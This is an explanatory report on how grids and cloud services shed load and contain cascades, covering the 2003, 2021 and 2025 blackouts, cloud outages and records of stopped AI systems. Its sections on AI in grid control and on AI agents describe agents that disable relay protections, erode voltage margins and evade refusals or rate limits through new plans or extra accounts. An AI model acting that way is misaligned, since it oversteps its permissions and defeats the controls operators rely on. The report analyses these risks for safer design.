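Suppose a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds suddenly has a 10 percent power shortage. The frequency falls at 0.1 × 60 / (2 × 5), or 0.6 Hz a second. If the first load-shedding step is at 59.5 Hz, the grid reaches it in about 0.8 seconds, or about 0.4 seconds with half the inertia. Inertia is declining in many grids because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics, which do not add inertia unless they are programmed to imitate it.

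The cuts also take time. If the relays and switches need 0.2 seconds to disconnect 5 percent of demand, the frequency falls to 59.38 Hz before the cut halves the shortage. It then falls at 0.3 Hz a second and after another 0.6 seconds reaches 59.2 Hz, which triggers a second round of cuts. Both rounds happen in under two seconds, before an operator could have read the first alarm.

The formula describes only the first moments after the failure. It leaves out reserves, and it ignores that many motors draw less power as frequency drops, so the real fall soon becomes slower than the estimate. It also treats the grid as one machine, although frequency drops faster near the failed plant. If other plants disconnect, the fall speeds up again. The formula also leaves out voltage problems, which can bring down a grid even when its frequency is normal.

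Most losses are much smaller than 10 percent. After a 1 percent loss, the same grid would take about eight seconds to reach 59.5 Hz, which gives the reserves time to stop the fall before any customer loses power.

### August 2003: the outage nobody ordered

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the blackout to Ohio in its 2004 final report. Soon after 2 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working, and the operators did not realize it. Over the next hour and a half, three of its high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines and lowered the voltage around Cleveland and Akron.

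At 4:05:57 p.m. a relay disconnected another line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. Power then surged around the Great Lakes into northern Ohio by other routes, overloading lines along the way. By 4:13 the cascade was over, and more than 260 power plants had shut down.

Inertia, reserves and under-frequency load shedding could not have helped during the afternoon, because the frequency stayed normal while the trouble built up. The grid had enough power but could no longer carry it safely into one area. The suitable buffer was a local outage ordered by operators. The task force's simulations indicated that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 would probably have prevented the cascade, limiting the blackout to part of one region instead of much of the Northeast.

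FirstEnergy's operators had time to shed load but did not know they needed to. They were like Magnani and Munro's players with poor signals, for whom a delay was worth little. Ordering an outage is also unpleasant, because it is certain to anger customers and, if it works, no one sees the blackout it prevented. The task force recommended legal protection for operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines.

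Once the cascade had begun, automatic load shedding cut thousands of megawatts of demand in New York and Ontario. Power stations were disconnecting at the same time, so the cuts could not catch up and most of the area went dark. Islanding worked better. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces separated from the failing grid and kept their power, as did an area of western New York supplied by large hydroelectric plants, which later helped restart its neighbors. No one had planned these boundaries for that day, and the islands survived where they happened to contain enough generation for their customers.

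### Texas, February 2021

In November 2020 ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, expected nearly 83,000 MW of capacity to be available for a winter peak of about 57,700 MW, a reserve margin of more than 40 percent. ERCOT later estimated that demand during a severe cold spell in mid-February 2021 would have reached about 76,800 MW if nobody had lost power. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable.

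The official inquiry was run jointly by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), regional bodies and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards. Their November 2021 report attributed about three-quarters of the generator failures to frozen equipment or fuel problems. A reserve margin protects well against plants failing separately, but in Texas the cold disabled many plants together, a common-mode failure, and also froze the gas wells that supplied them.

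Operators narrowly saved the grid by ordering power cuts. ERCOT began cutting off customers shortly after 1 a.m. on February 15, but power stations kept failing, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes at that level, many generators could have disconnected and taken the whole grid down. The frequency fell as low as 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz threshold for the first step of automatic load shedding. People had minutes to make decisions because the plants failed one after another and reserves slowed the fall in frequency.

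The outages reached 20,000 MW and lasted for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and over 200 died as a result of the storm. Utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but after sparing the circuits that served hospitals and other essential users, they had to cut off so many of the remaining customers that rotation was impossible. They also cut power to gas wells and processing plants, because most of these were not on the lists of critical customers, and this reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Load shedding addressed the danger of a falling frequency, but it could not replace the missing power, and a long outage in cold weather is itself deadly.

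The Texas grid is also an island by design, with only small connections to the rest of the country. This protects it from disturbances elsewhere but limits how much power it can import in an emergency. Two neighboring grid operators faced the same storm but could import large amounts of power from the east, and the most demand they had to cut at any one time was about 2,700 MW and 700 MW.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

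At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators, led by two people from unaffected operators. The panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes this as the first blackout of its kind, because high voltage brought the grid down.

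Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage. Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage differs from place to place, so voltage problems need local remedies.

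In the half hour before the collapse, the grid twice began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth between regions. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps left Spanish lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose.

From 12:32 p.m. the voltage on the Spanish grid rose quickly. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculated in *The Iberian Blackout* that when these plants' output fell by about 500 MW within 48 seconds, their absorption fell by about 100 megavars, the unit of reactive power. Relays then began disconnecting plants to protect them from the high voltage. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and relays disconnected more plants.

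The times in the table come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
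| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to other countries disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

The Granada equipment was absorbing 165 megavars when it disconnected. The voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts (kV), within even the stricter European limit of 420 kV. Some plants' relays measured the voltage behind a transformer, where it could be higher, and some disconnected plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Spain also let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted grid voltage and the level at which stations could disconnect.

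Load shedding worked as designed. The relays measured the frequency, which began to fall 22 seconds after the Granada loss and only two seconds before the last ordinary lines to France disconnected. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reported that the frequency dropped to 48 Hz as the cuts began. The three large losses had happened by then, so load shedding cannot have started the collapse.

But the load shedding probably did some harm, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. Albustami and Taha, working from the final report, list the disconnection of customers and of pumps at hydroelectric plants among the changes that raised the voltage in the last minute. They note that high voltages were widespread before and during the cuts. The cuts reduced the power shortage but worsened the high voltage that was causing power stations to disconnect. Power Magazine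 reports that such schemes often disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the customers, so each cut saves less power than planned. The panel concluded that the defense plans were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse".

More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either, since the panel's simulations showed that Iberia would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, said inertia that day was above the recommended level. According to the simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. Spain left some of its reserves unused, with about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations lowered the voltage. Reconnecting them required a person to decide and then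 switch them by hand, which was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

The European incident scale can also miss a fast failure, because it records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. A passage of the final report copied in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) says that voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. The overvoltage helped cause the blackout in both countries, but it was too short to count as a violation.

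Islanding protected the rest of Europe from significant disturbance, though a small part of southwestern France briefly lost power. Iberia became an island with too little generation and no control of its voltage. It had also been cut off in July 2021, for about an hour. Some customers lost power then, but the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe*, published by ACER, the EU's energy regulators' agency, reports no major damage. Spain had been importing power, so that separation caused a simple shortage of power, which under-frequency load shedding can correct.

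During the recovery, crews tried to restart several regions as separate islands, using power stations that can start without outside electricity. Several attempts failed, partly because nobody could control the output of small solar plants inside the islands. Those regions had to wait for power from their neighbors. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m.

The evidence for the chain of events is strong, because the panel combined timed measurements with simulations, but it is weaker on why particular plants disconnected. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that the panel could not explain some of these losses because the plants' owners had no fault records. Responsibility is in dispute. Red Eléctrica said its reactors had worked correctly and that certain power stations had failed to control the voltage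 as the rules required. The panel found that several large power stations fell short, but it also listed the manual reactors and Spain's wide voltage limits among the causes. It did not assign liability.

The panel recommended that operators automate the reactors, that generators respond to the actual voltage, and that defense plans react to fast voltage changes. These recommendations are voluntary. Albustami and Taha propose a tool that would calculate in advance, for each possible event, whether the voltage at any relay would pass its limit before controls could respond. In a simulated grid of 2,000 connection points built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. However, the tool needs the relay settings, and poor knowledge of those settings was one of Spain's problems. Where data are missing, the tool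 reports that it cannot judge the plant safe, which at least shows operators where they lack data.

### Data centers that leave together

Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a power station, and they now also have to prepare for a sudden loss of demand. A data center protects its computers with batteries or flywheels that take over the moment the grid voltage dips, followed by diesel generators if the trouble lasts. This buffer makes sense for each owner, but when many data centers in one area switch to it at once, the grid instantly loses as much demand as a city uses.

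NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an equipment failure that short-circuited a transmission line in northern Virginia on July 10, 2024. Because many faults clear by themselves, automatic switches tried to restore the line three times from each end. This fault did not clear, so the area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection handled each one correctly.

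Many data centers were set to switch to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and to stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected at that moment. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, much of it for hours. The grid handled the loss easily this time. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it.

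Both automatic systems worked as designed, but they interacted badly. The repeated attempts to restore the line caused the dips that the data centers were counting. The trading firms' automatic stops interacted in a similar way in the 2010 crash. If the data centers had been set to disconnect after different numbers of dips, they would have disconnected in smaller groups.

A larger event followed in Virginia on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, which operates the grid there and in much of the eastern United States. After a line failed at 7:56 a.m., data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, and a second wave of 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of the demand on its system. Rising voltage had also spread the disconnections in Spain, but there it was power stations that disconnected rather than customers.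 The process in Virginia stopped after two waves, and PJM rebalanced supply and demand within nine minutes by turning generators down.

Load shedding would have made this worse, since the grid had too little demand. The remedy is ride-through, a requirement that equipment stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM's operators said the fault had cleared normally and that the data centers were disconnecting too early. They had seen the same problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants.

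NERC escalated its warnings about large loads after replies to its earlier recommendations showed that companies generally lacked adequate procedures, according to its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). That document, issued on May 4, 2026, is a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, and lists seven "essential actions". NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large-load disconnections happen within seconds and leave operators little or no time to respond.

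Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Signals Growing Reliability Focus on Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the alert does not itself create new mandatory duties. According to the same firm's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), the alert asks grid companies to find out how data centers' protection settings respond to faults and to prevent the loss of data center demand after ordinary faults. Data centers are outside NERC's reliability standards, but NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to bring them in by creating a new category of registered company.

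On July 16, 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by December 31. These will not include voltage or frequency ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. In Texas, ERCOT has proposed its own ride-through rules. Slides from a February conference, published by NERC (2026), show about 5,700 MW of large loads operating there and another 17,000 MW at earlier stages of approval. New loads are therefore likely to connect before the rules requiring them to stay connected during disturbances take effect.

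### What AI may do in grid control

Automatic devices already make the fastest decisions on a grid, and most of them contain no AI. A load-shedding relay just compares one measurement with a fixed threshold, so engineers can test it and know exactly when it will act.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain that the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act allows such a system to run fully automatically, but requires a design that lets people oversee it, including, where relevant, built-in limits that the system cannot override. The Act does not specify which grid decisions an AI may take.

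Sharma and Pursiainen would accept full automation for balancing supply and demand within milliseconds or stopping an electrical cascade, where people are too slow, as long as other safeguards ensure safety. They would require a person's approval before an AI restores service or reconfigures the network. The worked example above supports automating the fast responses, since a grid can go through two rounds of cuts in under two seconds. The restoration in Spain fits the approval requirement, since it took many hours and left time for human judgment. Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument on law, standards and research on crises, and they did not test the scheme on a grid.

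AI agents are a newer idea in grid control. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for power systems and three other fields. It reports a gap between researchers' tests, which rely heavily on benchmarks, and what real operations require. It also found no safety guarantees for conditions unlike those the agents were built for. Such conditions arose in the Iberian blackout, the first European collapse caused by high voltage.

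Whether an AI can override grid protection depends on which systems it can access. A load-shedding relay acts on its own measurement in the substation, so software that only schedules power stations cannot stop it. But many modern relays accept new settings over a network, and an agent with access to those settings could raise or lower a threshold or switch a protection off. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report cited by Sharma and Pursiainen, discusses placing non-AI safety functions around equipment that AI controls. For a grid, this would mean keeping the relays and their settings outside the agent's permissions.

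An agent could also weaken a protection without altering it. On April 28, 2025, the operators who damped the oscillations followed an agreed procedure and kept the voltage within its permitted range, but their actions used up part of the margin between that range and the level at which plants disconnected. An AI told to run the grid as cheaply as possible within the same limits could reduce that margin every day. A limit it cannot override would not prevent this unless someone had set the limit to account for the voltage at which the relays disconnect plants.

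## Rate limits and staged releases in software, and the outages that tested them

Software engineers use much the same buffers as grid engineers, but in software a refusal can increase the load it was supposed to reduce. A grid operator who cuts off a neighborhood removes its demand, but when an overloaded server refuses a request, the program that sent it usually sends it again.

### Rate limits, circuit breakers and load shedding

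Many rate limits work as a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens and refills at a steady rate r. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, further actions wait or fail. A user who starts with a full bucket can take at most b + r·t actions in time t. With a bucket of 20 and a refill of 10 a minute, that is 20 + 10 × 15 = 170 actions in 15 minutes. If operators need 15 minutes to stop a faulty program, they must be able to cope with up to 170 wrong actions. The bucket's size matters only for short bursts, since over a whole day the same user could take 14,420 actions, only 20 of them from the initial bucket.

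*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in Google's engineering handbook, warns that rate limits often don't account for the health of the service they protect. A cap of 10 requests a minute stays the same whether the server is idle or failing, so it may not stop a failure that has already begun.

A software circuit breaker is code on the caller's side that stops calls to a failing service and tests the service before resuming. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the code counts failures. If, say, half of the last 20 calls fail, the breaker opens, and every call then fails immediately without reaching the service. After perhaps 30 seconds it becomes half-open and lets a few test calls through, whereas a stock exchange reopens to everyone at once after a halt. If the test calls succeed, the breaker closes, and if they fail, it opens for another 30 seconds.

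Servers can also shed load by rejecting some requests, and Google advises doing this early. If each request takes 0.1 seconds to process and ten are queued for every one the server can handle at a time, a new request takes 1.1 seconds, most of it spent waiting. In a longer queue, users give up and reload the page, and the server works on requests that nobody wants any more. Google therefore recommends short queues, and sometimes serving the newest request first. It also warns that rarely used emergency modes often fail when needed, and advises keeping a few servers near overload to test them.

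### Cells, staged releases and rollback

Large services often run as separate copies, called cells, that each handle a share of the work. With 20 equal cells, a fault in one should affect only a twentieth of customers. But this works only if nothing important depends on a single cell. On July 30, 2024, one internal cell of Kinesis, a data-streaming service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), performed badly for almost seven hours. This disrupted logging, container hosting and several other services in the region, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event*.

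In a staged release, engineers first install a new version on a small group of machines, called a canary, and watch for crashes. If nothing goes wrong, they move on to larger groups, waiting between steps, and they roll back to the previous version if a problem appears. Each wait has to be longer than the fault takes to appear, so a bug that occurs only at the end of the month can pass every stage of a week-long release. Rollback gives engineers a reversal window, but it helps only if the affected machines can still receive the old version.

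### How retries multiply the load

Programs retry failed requests because many failures are brief, and a second attempt a moment later usually works. But when the failure is caused by an overload, retries can make it worse. In Google's example, a web page, the server behind it and a further server behind that each make up to four attempts. One click by a user can then produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on a database that is already overloaded.

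That figure assumes every attempt fails. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* gives a case in which half of the attempts fail. Each layer then makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 attempts on average, and three layers multiply the load by about 6.6.

Retries can also turn a small overload into a large one. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which clients resend a second later along with 10,100 new ones. The server then rejects 200, and 300 the second after that, although the rate of new requests hasn't changed.

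Engineers have several ways to keep retries from overloading a system. Backoff makes a program wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter randomizes the waits so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. A retry budget caps the number of retries, for example at 60 a minute for each running program, after which failed requests aren't retried. Google also advises against retrying at several layers at once.

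Many programmers seem to skip these precautions. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) examined 200 popular Python projects and detected explicit retry code in 23. Of those, 14 had a configuration without backoff, and 22 never randomized the delay. In a simulation, ordinary retries lowered the share of successful requests from 55.4 percent to 41.5 percent. A circuit breaker brought the share to within one percentage point of the level without retries, so it removed the harm from retrying but added little benefit. The survey covers only Python, and its detector probably missed most of the retry code, since the study estimates that about 41 percent of the projects have some. Nobody has checked the simulated figures against a live service.

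Teams keep retries partly because they lower the error rate in ordinary conditions. Marc Brooker (2021) pointed out on his engineering blog that a team that reviews its daily error rate every week will keep adding them. Retries also make a small outage more likely to become a retry storm.

### Outages that outlast their cause

In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues gave the name "metastable" to failures that continue after the event that started them is over. They wrote that these failures are much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Perrow's system accidents are similar in this way, and in both kinds of failure every part may be working as its designers intended.

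*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a metastable failure develops. A service is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover by itself from a temporary overload, and vulnerable if it handles its normal load but could not recover from a large enough shock. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. Engineers add a cache, a fast store of recent answers that handles 90 percent of requests, so the service can now take 3,000 a second. If the cache is wiped, all 3,000 go to the database. Most of them time out, so few answers get back into the cache, and retries add to the load. The service stays down even though the cache works again. Operators accept this risk because a service kept in the stable state would serve far fewer customers with the same machines.

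Returning to normal traffic is not enough to end this state. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second but starts crashing at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will probably not help, because most of the servers are already down. If only a tenth are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 before the rest can restart.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the 22 failures going, and operators used load shedding in more than 55 percent. Both shares partly reflect the search, because the team looked for retries and heavy load shedding as signs of a metastable failure. Some reports also gave too little detail for a firm classification.

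*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) argues that load shedding treats a symptom. It attributes retry storms to the interaction between extra load and lost capacity, since a server wastes time acknowledging repeats of requests it has already served. On this view, engineers should change the order in which servers do their work. Load shedding is still useful alongside such a change, because operators can drop traffic within minutes during an outage, while a new scheduling rule usually requires new code.

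These failures are rare. Amazon staff wrote in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025) that retries, caches, health checks and similar mechanisms prevent or contain the vast majority of failures in the public cloud. The claim is plausible, although they were judging their own employer's systems. It explains why companies keep mechanisms that occasionally make an outage worse.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

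CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it sent out a small data file describing suspicious behavior to look for, and the file made computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at hospitals and airlines.

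The file contained a rule that compared 21 values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it accessed memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software had never needed to read a value there. The program that checked new files was written on the assumption that all 21 values would be available, and it approved this file, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

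The missing buffer was a staged release. CrowdStrike already released its program code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that data files skipped these steps because they were meant to answer new attacks quickly. Delaying them does leave customers exposed. But if the first stage had contained one machine in a hundred, and staff had noticed the crashes before the next stage, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since added stages for these files and given customers control over when they receive them.

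The rollback did not spread the failure, and it protected computers that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes. It did little for those that had already crashed, because many crashed again on restarting before they could download a correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again by July 29, ten days after the outage.

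Other companies have made the same exception for data. On June 12, 2025, Google inserted a policy change with blank fields into the system that checks customers' usage quotas. The data reached every region within seconds and crashed the quota software in each, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). Google's rate-limiting system had connected regions that were otherwise separate.

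Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in November and December 2025. The second lasted about 25 minutes but affected 28 percent of the applications on its network. Cloudflare responded with a plan called "Fail Small", which included safer configuration changes (Cloudflare, 2025). While that work was under way, another change accidentally withdrew some customers' internet routes (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Later in 2026, Cloudflare announced that the plan was complete.

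### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 began in the system that publishes network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One program regularly made a new list of addresses, and three copies of a second program, in separate locations, installed the newest list. Each copy checked once, before it started, that its list was newer than the one in use.

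That night one copy ran unusually slowly while another installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow copy, relying on a check that was by then out of date, overwrote the new list with its old one, which the other copy then deleted because it was old. This left no addresses, so programs in the region could not find the database, and none of the copies could repair the records. AWS had run three copies so that one failure would not stop the updates, but this fault required two of them to interact, which is the danger of duplicate parts that Perrow described.

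Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure, but the outage went on for nearly 12 more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses a management program that keeps a temporary registration, or lease, for each physical server. The program needs the database to renew leases, so they had been expiring all night. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* calls this "congestive collapse" and says that the company had no procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 all the leases were back.

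The backlog then moved to the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Some machines started without working connections, so they failed their health checks, the automatic tests that decide whether a machine should receive traffic. The load balancers, which share traffic among machines, repeatedly removed them and put them back. This overloaded the checking system, and automatic failover began taking healthy machines out of service. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m., which returned the healthy machines to service.

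Some buffers worked during the outage. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But the automatic failover spread the damage. AWS promised to cap how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, and to limit incoming work more tightly as the queue grows. Either change might have shortened the outage, though AWS has published no test of how they would have performed that night.

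### Microsoft Azure, 2026

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had a similar outage on February 2 and 3, 2026, even though the change that caused it was released in stages. An automated job was supposed to block anonymous access to storage accounts that did not need it, but faulty data made it block accounts that virtual machines read from when they start. The job went region by region, but a defect in the health assessment between stages let it continue, and it spread widely and quickly. Microsoft stopped the job at 21:18 UTC, more than three hours after customers first had problems. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) dates the start to 18:03. Singal, in an early news report, gave 19:46, which the status history lists as the time when staff connected the problems in different regions.

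Microsoft tested the rollback in one region and then applied it to the others one by one. As access returned, jobs that had been waiting for hours resumed together and overwhelmed the service that lets programs prove their identity to each other. Automatic retries added more traffic. When the service in the eastern United States reached its limit, the routing system sent the retries to the western region, which also became overloaded.

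Engineers added capacity twice, and both times the retries used it up. Shortly before 4 a.m. they began removing all traffic, waited for the machines to recover, and let requests back in gradually. The service was back to normal at 6:05 a.m. The rollback had set off a second failure, and the failover had carried it to another region. Staging the rollback by region was not enough, because within each region the waiting work still returned all at once.

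In February, a faulty health check let a bad change continue. On September 29, 2026, health checks instead made the system restart machines that only needed less traffic, in the Swedish data centers that run Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. A planned update had cleared caches at a busy time, and traffic to an internal service rose to about 20 times its normal level. Each machine's health check required a database connection, and when connections ran out, the system kept restarting the machines, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Adding machines did not help. Service recovered only after engineers removed that requirement, more than five and a half hours after the trouble began.

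The next day, a restriction expired, and a large number of delayed updates went out at once to Azure's network gateways in over 30 regions. Some gateways counted as healthy before they had loaded their settings, so the update moved on to their backups too early and those gateways lost their connections. After about 30 minutes without new settings, they loaded the last version that had worked, which restored the connections automatically. The overloaded service could not block this repair because the old settings were stored on the gateways.

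Security measures can also disrupt service. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 23, 2026, an infrastructure provider's automatic defenses against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption to ChatGPT and other OpenAI products, which had begun to recover from a network failure.

### When the caller is an AI agent

Most of these buffers are designed for callers that repeat the same request. An ordinary program does this when it is refused, usually from the same account, but an AI agent can change its plan. If one database tool refuses a call, the agent might write its own script or request the same data from another service. A limit on retries of the same request does not count these attempts, because each one looks new. If an agent tries four plans, and each goes through the three layers in Google's example, the database could receive 256 attempts instead of 64. A circuit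 breaker in front of one service may also push the agent towards another, much as Azure's routing moved the retries from one region to the next.

An agent can also run as many copies at once, each with its own account, so a limit on each account does not cap their combined actions. A limit on the thing being changed, such as 170 edits to a customer database in 15 minutes from all callers combined, would cap them. But one busy agent could use up this allowance and block the staff who need to fix its mistakes, so the staff would need a separate allowance. A shared counter also connects systems that were separate, as Google's quota system did.

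A circuit breaker counts failures, so it does not stop harmful calls that succeed. Microsoft's February job caused this kind of harm without an AI agent, when an authorized program made valid changes to the wrong accounts. An agent with permission to edit live systems directly could also bypass staged releases, as CrowdStrike's data files did. Companies should be especially careful when they update the model or instructions behind many agents, because the change reaches every agent at once unless they release it in stages.

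Refusals can also be wrong. During another OpenAI outage, a configuration change overloaded shared infrastructure, and requests from the coding agent Codex received error 429, which normally means that a user has sent too many requests. OpenAI acknowledged that these rejections were wrong. An agent that waits after a false refusal loses some time, but one whose training has rewarded it for working around false refusals may also work around correct ones. However, unlike a simple retry loop, an agent can read an error message that explains the refusal and gives a time to try again.

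It is unclear how often agents respond in these ways. The post-mortems from AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI do not separate agents' traffic from other traffic, and the 20-fold surge at Azure OpenAI came from emptied caches and software defects. Operators could find out by labeling each call with the task it belongs to, then counting the calls each task makes after a refusal, across all its tools and accounts.

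## Incident records of AI agents: what was stopped, and by whom

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses involving AI systems, for cases in which something stopped the system. Nothing stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents he kept for analysis.

### Counting stops

Perez, a law professor, started with the 1,480 incidents that were in the catalog in May 2026. He used 80 of them to develop coding instructions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the other 1,400. For each incident, the models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

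He finalized the instructions before coding began. He also registered his rules for settling disagreements between the models before applying them, though by then he had seen how the models disagreed on 200 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A decision by a company or other private body | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
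| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system, in real time | 32 |

Technical cutoffs, the type of stop most like a trading halt, were the rarest. People with the authority to withdraw a system made most of the stops. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it produced racist posts, and American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes.

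Such stops can be much broader than intended. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until July 1.

The 80 percent figure depends on what counts as a stop. In 2016 a security robot hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall, and the mall docked its robots within days. Perez did not code the docking as a stop because the harm was already over. But he counted Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, as a stop. The difference between the two cases is unclear. The figure also leaves out repairs, such as restoring lost data from a backup.

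### What was missing

Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the technology or the legal authority to carry it out.

Legal authority was missing in 506 of those 632 incidents, and technology in the other 126. One example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. The proportions were very different for incidents of physical harm and for incidents involving agents.

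| Incidents where a stop was possible but absent | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agents, all types of harm | 5 | 30 |

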